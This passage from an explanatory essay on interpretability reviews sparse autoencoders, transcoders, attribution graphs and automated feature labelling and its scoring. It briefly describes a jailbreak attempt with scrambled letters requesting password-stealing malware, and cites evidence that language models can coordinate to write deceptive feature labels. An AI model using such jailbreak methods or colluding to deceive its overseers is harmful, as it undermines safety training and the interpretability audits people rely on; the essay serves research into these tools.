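where the minimum and maximum run over inputs on which $a$ is off. If the two latents switch on independently and rarely, then $b$ is sometimes off while $a$ is off, which gives −1, and sometimes far above its average, which gives a value above 1. Every angle satisfies the condition, so the pair is stable.

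Now let $a$ be "dog" and $b$ be "labrador". When no dog is present there is no labrador either, so the interval shrinks to the single value −1. Then $\cos\theta$ must be 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. A dictionary with distinct latents for "dog" and "labrador" can therefore always lower its loss. Splitting avoids this by having only latents for breeds, which never overlap, and absorption avoids it by turning "dog" into "dog of a breed without its own latent". Finding breed latents and no dog latent therefore doesn't show whether the network has a general representation of dogs.

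Dorrell derives other oddities in the same way. If a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", it mixes the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the network stores the two at right angles. SAEs for Gemma 2 contain pairs of latents that point in opposite directions and are active on a large share of inputs. In Dorrell's one-dimensional case, a quantity above its minimum on more than half of the inputs needs such a pair, because activations cannot be negative. Representing a combination as a single latent always gives a lower loss, so splitting can continue until, in the extreme, each data point has its own latent.

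Dorrell also checked the pairwise condition on a real SAE for GPT-2 Small. None of 14 million pairs of latents violated it on the web text used for training, and none did on English Wikipedia. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. They also appeared on activations from other layers, and there were more of them the further the layer was from the one the SAE was trained on. In one case, a latent for French loan words was active across much of the French text, including every time a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" was active.

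A dictionary that fails this test no longer fits the data. Passing is less informative, because it shows only that the latents fit the loss, and they may still not be the network's features. An agent auditing a coding model with a dictionary trained on web text could run the test with little compute before trusting the labels. However, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell derived them for an idealised dictionary without the limits of a real encoder.

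### Different latents from a different seed

A random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only this seed. An algorithm matched each latent in one SAE with a partner in the other, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each match.

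Dictionaries of about 32,000 latents trained on the small model Pythia 160M from different random seeds shared 42% of their latents, while dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even among nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these still had good labels, so a good label doesn't mean that another seed would produce the same latent. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, although its nearest partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words.

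A later experiment makes the set of learned latents look less arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent reappeared about 75% of the time. Around half of the latents came back in nearly every run, and about a tenth in almost none. Part of the difference from the earlier figures probably comes from the model, the layer, the smaller dictionary, and the matching of latents by decoder direction alone.

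The unstable latents mostly responded to rare surface patterns, such as pieces of words. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. Together, the unstable latents spanned roughly the same region of activation space in every run, so the runs may differ in how they divide that region. The team reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 features shared a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

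This is fairly reassuring about how SAEs work on average. It is less reassuring for safety audits, because a latent for something rare and important could also have little effect on the average loss. Stability also doesn't show that a latent is right, because if the loss favours absorption, every run may produce the same "starts with S" latent with the same gap.

### Representations that are not single directions

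Some of the network's representations seem to have a shape other than a direction, though so far we have treated features as directions and asked whether an SAE finds them. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 latents whose combined output forms a loop for the days of the week, which suggests that the network stores the days in a circle.

Suppose a representation is a perfect circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has eight evenly spaced directions with one latent active at a time. On average, the dictionary leaves about 5% of the squared length unexplained. With sixteen directions this falls to about 1.3%, and it keeps shrinking as the dictionary gets wider. But turning all the directions by the same angle doesn't change the average error, so the loss gives no reason to prefer one set to another. If two latents may be active, neighbouring directions can rebuild every point exactly,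 but the choice of angle is still arbitrary. Each latent would get a sensible label, such as "late in the week", but a different seed would give different latents and labels.

Usha Bhalla and others made a more general version of this point in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). As Gerasimov and colleagues summarise it, a concept with several dimensions can have several valid sets of latents, so we should expect differences between seeds. Paulo and Belrose had similarly suggested that each run might turn a curved representation into straight pieces in a different way.

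If a network represents something as a circle, the unit would be the whole circle, or the plane that contains it. An agent that switches off one latent would remove an arbitrary slice of the circle and might report the effect as the function of a feature.

### Better dictionaries and the case for atoms

Newer designs reduce some of these problems. To reduce hedging, Chanin and colleagues propose a variant of the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Dorrell notes that the opposed pairs in Gemma 2 disappear if activations may be negative. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on GPT-2. At an L0 of 64, a TopK SAE explained 89.2% of the variance, but 9.8% of its latents were unstable. A version trained for several levels of sparsity at once explained 87.6%, with 2.8% of its latents unstable. An older type that uses a sparsity penalty had only 0.3%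 unstable latents at a similar L0 but explained 83.3%. The team also built a more stable dictionary from the latents that recurred most across runs, with almost no loss in reconstruction after some further training.

A more ambitious defence is that the true units exist and that SAEs find them under the right conditions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every representation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of $M$, which they call atoms, and that the atoms are distinct enough for the amount of each to be recoverable. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, the atoms are essentially the only efficient dictionary. No other dictionary can describe all the representations with fewer than $K$ active entries, and any dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries needs at least $2K$ active entries on some input.

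A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. A well-trained dictionary of $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The theorem requires that any atom can occur without any other, but a further version covers atoms that only occur with a broader one. It predicts that a broad latent which disappears through splitting should come back in a still larger dictionary.

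The team tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while a standard statistical method that doesn't use sparsity never got above 15%. The team also found that a latent for "starts with a" missed more cases starting with "ab" as dictionaries grew, then recovered as predicted. It was active on 96% of those cases in the smallest dictionary, 24% with 2,048 latents, and 95% with 131,072.

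That return seems to contradict Dorrell, whose conditions rule out stable latents for both "dog" and "labrador", but the two theories concern different losses. Dorrell's loss penalizes activation, so merging two latents always reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues limit how many latents may be active and apply no penalty within that limit, so merging has no benefit if the limit is high enough. Their results support this explanation, since the dip at medium sizes disappeared when they allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries.

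These tests support the idea that common latents are more than accidents of size or data. They are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's results, because frequent latents can persist while the rare ones in a wide dictionary depend on the seed. But the uniqueness theorem assumes that atoms exist, and the experiments can't show that the largest dictionary has found them. The guarantee covers only a small share of a dictionary's latents, though simulations did better. The theory is also untested on the residual stream, where most interpretability work takes place. On curved representations, Peng and colleagues reply that straight directions with correlated activations can produce curves, and they show small sets of latents that trace out dates and colours. This answers the claim that SAEs can't represent curves, but it doesn't settle whether the network uses the separate latents or the curve.

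### What more width or data would fix

Developers can easily make a dictionary wider or train it for longer, and automation makes both easier still. The effect depends on the problem.

| Problem | Wider dictionary | More training data | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Helps | Helps if the data contain the feature | Data chosen for the task |
| Splitting and absorption | Usually worse with a sparsity penalty; may help if enough latents can be active | Little effect | Higher L0 |
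| Hedging from too few latents | Helps | Little effect | Matryoshka variants |
| Mixing from a low L0 | Little effect | Little effect | Higher L0 |
| Dependence on the seed | Worse | Helps up to a point | Pooling latents from several runs |
| Curved representations | Finer pieces of the same curve | Little effect | Units with several dimensions |

More data has little effect on splitting, absorption and hedging because it only brings training closer to the dictionary that minimizes the loss, and that dictionary has these faults. A different kind of data might reduce hedging if it breaks the correlation between two features. Longer training makes latents more repeatable, but in GPT-2 the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

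The remedies can also conflict. Raising L0 should reduce mixing, and it removed the splitting that Peng and colleagues saw at medium sizes. But in the TopK dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, increasing L0 from 32 to 80 raised the share of unstable latents from 5.3% to 11.8%. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between seeds when more latents were active. An automated search that maximised agreement between seeds could therefore select an L0 low enough to mix features in every run.

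## What replacement models and circuit tracing leave unexplained

Circuit tracing relies more heavily on a dictionary than labelling does, because its transcoders replace part of the network's computation. The resulting circuits can omit steps that the network takes or include steps that it doesn't. Ameisen and colleagues, who developed Anthropic's version of the method, measured both problems.

### From a prompt to an attribution graph

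The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. An ordinary transcoder imitates the MLP of a single layer. In a CLT, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $a^{\ell}$ the activations of the latents that read it, the replaced layer is

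$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. As with an ordinary transcoder, training balances the error in approximating the real MLP output $y^{\ell}$ against a sparsity penalty, but here both are summed over all layers.

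Next, researchers build the replacement model by substituting the CLT for all the MLPs. Its attention layers work as before. But each layer now receives the slightly wrong outputs of earlier layers, and the CLT was not trained on such inputs.

Since this model often gives a different answer from the original, the team builds a corrected version for each prompt, the local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on the others, and the numbers it uses to rescale its activations (normalisation). The local model keeps both fixed. At every layer and position, the team then adds the missing part of the MLP output, $y^{\ell}-\hat{y}^{\ell}$, as a constant. The final output now matches the original exactly, however poor the CLT is. The constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence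 other nodes but have no inputs of their own.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another is linear. The edge from a source latent $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ to a target latent $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{T} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $W_{\text{dec},s}$ contains the directions it writes, and $W_{\text{enc},t}$ is the direction that the target reads. The matrix $J$ describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns carry a vector from the source's layer and position to the target's. The weights of all edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose an earlier latent contributes 2.0, a token 0.5 and an error node 1.5. The total is 4.0, and more than a third of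 it comes from the error node, which the graph doesn't explain.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. They take the absolute values of the edge weights, rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, and collect them in a matrix $A$. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is an entry of

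$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

In the last step, researchers merge related latents into "supernodes", mostly by hand. When the 18-layer research model in the paper had to complete the acronym of the made-up National Digital Analytics Group, three latents responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt only the initial D mattered, and all three latents fed the same later ones, so the researchers treated them as one unit. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. The boxes in a finished diagram therefore depend on what the annotator, whether a person or an AI agent, thinks matters for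 the prompt. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs for models that already have transcoders.

### How much of the computation the graphs cover

The replacement model without error nodes is the harsher test. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model built from the largest CLT, which had 10 million latents, predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The match is probably better on easier tokens, but those are less interesting to explain. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 10-million-latent CLT and 21.7% for the largest CLT trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

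The team calculated two scores to see how much influence passes through error nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from latents and tokens. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the tokens of the prompt. On a prompt about how to reach a patent examiner, which the model completes with "telephone", the CLT graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes. These figures are for one prompt and are not averages.

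With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness on the same prompt was almost as high, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. Longer paths could account for most of this difference. If explained sources supply 80% of the input at every step, $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the influence is explained after two steps but only $0.8^4 = 41\%$ after four. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph.

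Pruning makes a graph readable but lowers its completeness, because the discarded nodes count as errors. The team showed the effect on another acronym prompt:

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published case studies probably show the method at its best.

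Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph also shows which information moved between tokens but not why the network moved it. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt". In simple transformers, an attention head predicts "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows only that the earlier "Sally" made "Sally" a likely output. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this problem made their graphs "essentially useless".

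By default, graphs also leave out inactive latents, which can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that promote declining to answer, and the names of well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to find out why these latents were inactive. Researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. An agent given only one graph could not make this comparison.

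### What is in the residual

If the missing part were only noise, or only rare features that a larger dictionary would pick up, error nodes would be a temporary problem. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They looked for the linear map $B$ that best predicts an SAE's error from the original activation, which divides the activation into three parts:

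$$x = \text{SAE}(x) + Bx + n(x)$$

The second term is the linear error. The third, $n(x)$, is the nonlinear error, which neither the SAE nor the linear map accounts for.

The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. SAEs tend to return activations that are slightly too small, but the team checked that the map did more than undo this shrinkage. They concluded that SAEs largely fail to learn some sizeable regions of activation space.

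Wider dictionaries reduced the linear error. But in the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed about the same as dictionaries grew, unless more latents were allowed to be active. In other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. The team also extrapolated the trend for a middle layer and found that some linear error remained at very large widths. This fits an earlier result by Gao and colleagues, whose best formula for reconstruction error as a function of dictionary size included a constant error that remains at any size.

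Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automatic measure of interpretability. These modest differences support the view that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features, but they don't prove that it contains none.

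Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had mixed results. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more accurate algorithm lowered the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the network explained 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error. All of these results concern SAEs, so the proportions may differ for the transcoders in attribution graphs.

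Wider SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. An agent that repeats an analysis with a larger SAE from the same family therefore doesn't get a fully independent check, because both SAEs are likely to be weakest on the same tokens.

The missing parts affect the network's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Engels and colleagues found that linear and nonlinear error each reduced performance roughly in proportion to its size.

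Networks may be more sensitive to realistic changes in their activations than to random ones, which could explain why some researchers suspected that SAE errors were especially harmful. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found that inserting SAE reconstructions worsened predictions more than random changes of the same size did. The difference disappeared when later experiments compared the errors with changes in the direction of another real activation.

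### How small errors grow and where they hide

In the replacement model, each layer works on inputs that already contain errors and adds more. As a simplified illustration, let $E_{\ell}$ be the accumulated error entering layer $\ell$, let $\varepsilon$ be the new error from each layer, and let $k$ be the factor by which a layer enlarges or shrinks the existing error:

$$E_{\ell+1} = k\,E_{\ell} + \varepsilon$$

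If each of 17 layers, the number in the CLT for the research model, adds a new error of 5% of the size of the activations, the final error depends on how the layers change earlier errors, even when the quality of the individual transcoders stays the same. The final error is 42% if each layer shrinks earlier errors by a tenth ($k=0.9$), 85% if layers pass them on unchanged, and about 200% if each layer enlarges them by a tenth.

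Adding error nodes removes the discrepancy on the original prompt, but it can return as soon as something changes. Let $M$ be the real MLP, $T$ its transcoder and $x_0$ the input on the original prompt. If an experiment changes the input by $\delta$, the local replacement model returns

$$T(x_0+\delta) + \big[M(x_0) - T(x_0)\big]$$

and the real layer returns $M(x_0+\delta)$. With $\delta=0$ the two are identical for any transcoder at all. An exact match on the prompt is therefore no evidence that the transcoder would respond to a change as the network does.

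Ameisen and colleagues measured this by making the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably in later layers, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction. The team suspects that the missing normalisation in the local model causes much of the difference in size. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse on this test.

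A low average error can also hide an omission that changes the model's behavior. Suppose an activation is $(10,\ 0.5)$ and a later layer triggers a refusal when the second number exceeds 0.2. A dictionary that returns $(10,\ 0)$ misses only 0.25% of the squared length, but the replacement model no longer refuses. If such an activation occurs on one token in ten thousand, the omission barely changes the average error. Engels and colleagues found that errors do damage in proportion to their size, but they averaged over ordinary text, so their finding doesn't rule out cases like this.

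In the circuit-tracing paper, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware that steals passwords, with the letters scrambled to get past its safety training. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They weren't surprised, because the prompt was unlike typical text. But unusual prompts like this are often the ones safety auditors want to understand.

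### The right output by a different route

A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the layer computes them, a problem researchers call mechanistic unfaithfulness. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, interpretability and faithfulness in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but they measured faithfulness by how well the model still predicted text. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changed with the move from SAEs to transcoders. A transcoder's description of a computation can be false, whereas even an odd set of SAE directions can be a valid description of what activations contain.

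His example is a layer that returns the absolute value of each input. Two ReLU neurons per input do this exactly:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Trained on varied data, a transcoder finds these two units almost perfectly. Olah then made one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a latent that recognises $p$ and outputs $p$:

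$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

The original layer does not treat the repeated input $p$ differently from other inputs. Sparsity training favours a latent specific to $p$ because it replaces three active latents with one. Olah found that such latents form when training combines repeated data with pressure towards sparsity.

The real layer and the shortcut give the same output on $p$. With $\lambda = 2$ and $b = 5$ (values chosen for illustration) and no other latent active, both return $(1,1,1)$. If the first input drops to 0.9, the real layer returns $(0.9, 1, 1)$, since each output depends only on its own input, but the shortcut returns $(0.8, 0.8, 0.8)$. An attribution graph drawn on $p$ would also falsely show each output depending on all three inputs.

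Olah called the note very preliminary, and real MLPs are much more complicated. A transcoder also has to match the network after every layer, which limits how far its computation can differ from the network's. But real training text contains repeated passages, and a network may memorise some of them. A latent for a famous passage could reflect memorisation by the network or by the transcoder.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can shorten paths more than per-layer transcoders can, because its latents can write to many layers at once. Ameisen and colleagues saw this with an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark. Per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT collapsed into latents at the first layer. This made the graph easier to read, but they warned that it might hide a real exchange between the Copenhagen and Denmark latents.

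*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studies a two-layer network built by hand, so the true circuit is known. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. A CLT trained on this network reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents formed a lookup table that detected combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did find the second step.

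The sparsity penalty explains the shortcut. It depends on the combined length of everything a latent writes, so a latent that is already active adds little to the penalty by writing to more layers. Writing equally strongly to four layers incurs about twice the penalty of writing to one, while using four separate latents would incur four times the penalty.

The evidence from real models is less direct. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. The researchers then traced how Gemma-2-2B continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". In the CLT graph, the model appeared to have memorised the text. The per-layer graph contained latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and memorised text had a smaller influence. These verb latents responded to 11 of 20 new prompts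 with such lists and to none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling".

That favours the per-layer account, though the true circuit in Gemma is unknown. The longer online version of *Cross-Layer Transcoders* acknowledges that the model may rely on a lookup table here, and that the intermediate steps may be artefacts of the per-layer transcoders. Either way, the choice of transcoder changed the conclusion from memorisation to general grammar for the same prompt and network.

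### Testing the circuits and improving the tools

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original network. Shi and colleagues likewise reserve the strongest claims about a feature for cases where an intervention produced a measured change in behaviour. When adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to work out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer separately. When the researchers suppressed the latents for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit changed but the tens digit did not. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first latent off.

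These tests are easier to pass than they sound. They keep the attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, and inject the same directions used to calculate its edges. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this nearly guarantees the predicted direct effects, so only the indirect effects further along a path are informative. The researchers also usually changed whole supernodes, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push latents well below zero to change the output. An agent free to make the same choices could find support for many graphs. Interventions on latents also can't test a step for which the dictionary has no latent.

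Interventions can still expose the shortcut in the XOR network. Blocking the connection between the two layers breaks the original network, although the CLT circuit implies that it should make no difference. This test intervenes on the network's own parts, which is easy in the XOR network because every quantity has its own direction. In a language model, a researcher would first have to find the intermediate step.

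Better transcoders may remove some of the shortcuts. Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's responses to small changes as well as its outputs:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

Each $J$ is a Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute-value example, adding this penalty removed the memorised latent but left some others slightly distorted. A perfect match might be undesirable in a real network, because superposition adds small responses that belong to unrelated features.

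For CLTs, the most obvious fix is to penalize a latent separately for each layer it writes to. The XOR work had not yet tested this, but a commenter tried it in a small experiment with Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. Another option is to let latents write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training but would still allow short jumps.

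Attention may be harder to add, because how strongly one position attends to another depends on pairs of latents, one at each position. With about a hundred active latents per position, there are about 10,000 pairs for every two positions and every attention head. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed attention among the most important directions for future work and suggested training sparse replacements for the attention layers as well.

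Some researchers would prefer to read circuits from the weights between latents, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that many large weights connect latents that never activate together, so those connections probably do nothing. In a 2026 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers measured how individual weights affected a trained transformer's loss. They found helpful and harmful weights at every size, so keeping only the largest would miss parts of real circuits and include spurious ones.

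Until better replacements exist, an easy precaution is to trace the same prompt with both a CLT and per-layer transcoders. Automation makes this practical for thousands of prompts, and disagreements like the one over the MIT licence would show where to look more closely. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the latent that memorised $p$ came from an ordinary one-layer transcoder, and a CLT trained on the same repeated data could well learn it too.

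## When language models both label features and grade the labels

Attribution graphs are readable only if their latents have labels. For a large dictionary, a language model writes nearly all of these, and often the same model grades them. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and record where a latent is active.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model, the labeller, with the active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.
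3. Give the label and some further text to a second model, the grader, and ask it to predict where the latent is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

### From simulation to detection and fuzzing

The procedure is older than the use of SAEs on language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. GPT-4 then read only the label and predicted the neuron's activation on every token, which the team called simulation. With $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ for the predicted one, the score is the correlation

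$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A perfect simulation scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the neuron's activity score about 0. OpenAI reported just over 1,000 neurons that scored at least 0.8, or about one in 300, and found most of them uninteresting. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of 0.15 and describes the automatic labels as too broad.

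A label can be too broad and still score well. Suppose a neuron is active on 5 tokens in 1,000, and the label leads GPT-4 to predict 10 active tokens, including the right five. Half of those 10 are wrong, but the correlation between predicted and actual activity is still about 0.7.

Simulation also takes a lot of compute. EleutherAI replaced it with two yes-or-no tasks in the open-source library now called Delphi. In detection, the grader sees whole passages and decides which ones activate the latent. The original version used 50 activating passages, drawn evenly from weak to strong activations, and 20 random passages on which the latent was inactive. In fuzzing, every passage has some marked tokens, and the grader decides whether the marks are in the right places. Scoring five passages took about 780 prompt tokens, compared with 24,000 for simulation. The average of the two scores correlated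 at 0.61 with simulation scores. However, the grader in fuzzing mostly failed to reject wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens.

### Where the circularity lies

*DECODE* calls the procedure a self-referential loop, because language models both write the labels and judge them. But the loop isn't closed, because the activations in step 4 come from the network and its dictionary, and agreement between the two language models can't change them. If the labeller writes "legal terms" for a latent that is active on recipes, the grader's predictions will be wrong and the score will be low.

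The labeller and grader may still share biases. For example, if both take "formal language" to mean contracts, the label can score well but mislead a human who reads the term more broadly. *DECODE* warns that agreement between labellers may come from a shared bias, and cites evidence that language models can coordinate to write deceptive labels.

The more serious circularity concerns the unit being labeled, because the test treats the latent's own activations as the correct answers. For example, the absorbed "starts with S" latent is active on "sand" but not on "short". The test therefore counts "short" as a negative example, and a grader that correctly applies the label to "short" loses points. The score measures how well a description fits the latent, and would be the same even if the network never used the latent.

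In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested neuron labels for both fit and causal role. They first checked whether a neuron activates on all text about the labelled concept and on no other text. They then intervened on the neuron to check whether it plays a causal part in how the network handles that concept. Even the labels in which GPT-4 had the most confidence had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy". These labels were from 2023 and described neurons, which are often polysemantic, so labels for SAE latents may do better. But a high score for fit doesn't guarantee that the network uses the unit.

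### Good scores without reading the label

Some tests of fit can also be passed without reading the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents and their labels. For 500 random latents from GPT-2 Small, the passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the activating ones the strongest activation was on the middle token. The wrong marks were almost never on that token. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, regardless of the label, gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on positive and negative examples) of 0.979. The language models that graded these labels scored 0.838.

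Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code, and the exact result for this rule depends on that reconstruction. A rule that only counts the marks depends less on the reconstruction and reached 0.969. Chen also found that Delphi, as the code stood, tested each latent on 50 passages, 10 of which it had already shown to the labeller.

The labels still carry information. Chen cut new passages from ordinary text at random points, so the position of the peak was no longer a clue. On these passages, a commercial model simulated activations with a correlation of 0.331 when it had the right labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between latents. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. There was also little sign that the original graders had relied on the middle token. In a test of only 49 latents and one grader, Chen could not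 show that the shortcut changed which latents scored best. Even so, a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret until someone reports how a rule that ignores the label scores on the same test.

Scores also depend on which passages are randomly sampled. van der Ben and colleagues measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between latents. When they drew new passages from the same collection of text, the reliability of detection scores was only 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on the larger Apertus-8B. For three of the four scores they tested, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording a label without changing its meaning had little effect on detection scores, with reliability of 0.82 and 0.93 on the two models, but it changed fuzzing scores much more, with reliability of only 0.24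 and 0.27.

The average scores were fairly stable, so anyone looking only at averages would miss this. An agent that picks the best-labelled latents from a single run could be picking largely at random. Chen found more agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between one grader's scores on two sets of passages, so the size of the problem probably depends on the grader and the test.

### Rare latents and base rates

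The tests also contain a much higher share of activating passages than ordinary text does. In SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, the grader gets 14 passages, of which 4 activate the latent and 10 are random, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). A grader that marked every passage as non-activating would be right 71% of the time.

Suppose a label leads the grader to say "yes" on 90% of active tokens (hits) and 10% of inactive ones (false alarms). On a balanced test with 100 of each, the grader says "yes" 100 times and is right 90 times, so its precision is 90%. Now suppose the latent is active on one token in 10,000, which is realistic for a specific latent. On ordinary text, the precision is

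$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.1} \approx 0.0009$$

or about 0.09%. In a million tokens, the grader would say "yes" 100,080 times and be right 90 times. To reach 90% precision with the same hit rate, it could raise a false alarm on only about one inactive token in 100,000. Twenty random negatives cannot test for this. Even if the grader makes no mistakes on them, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 10%.

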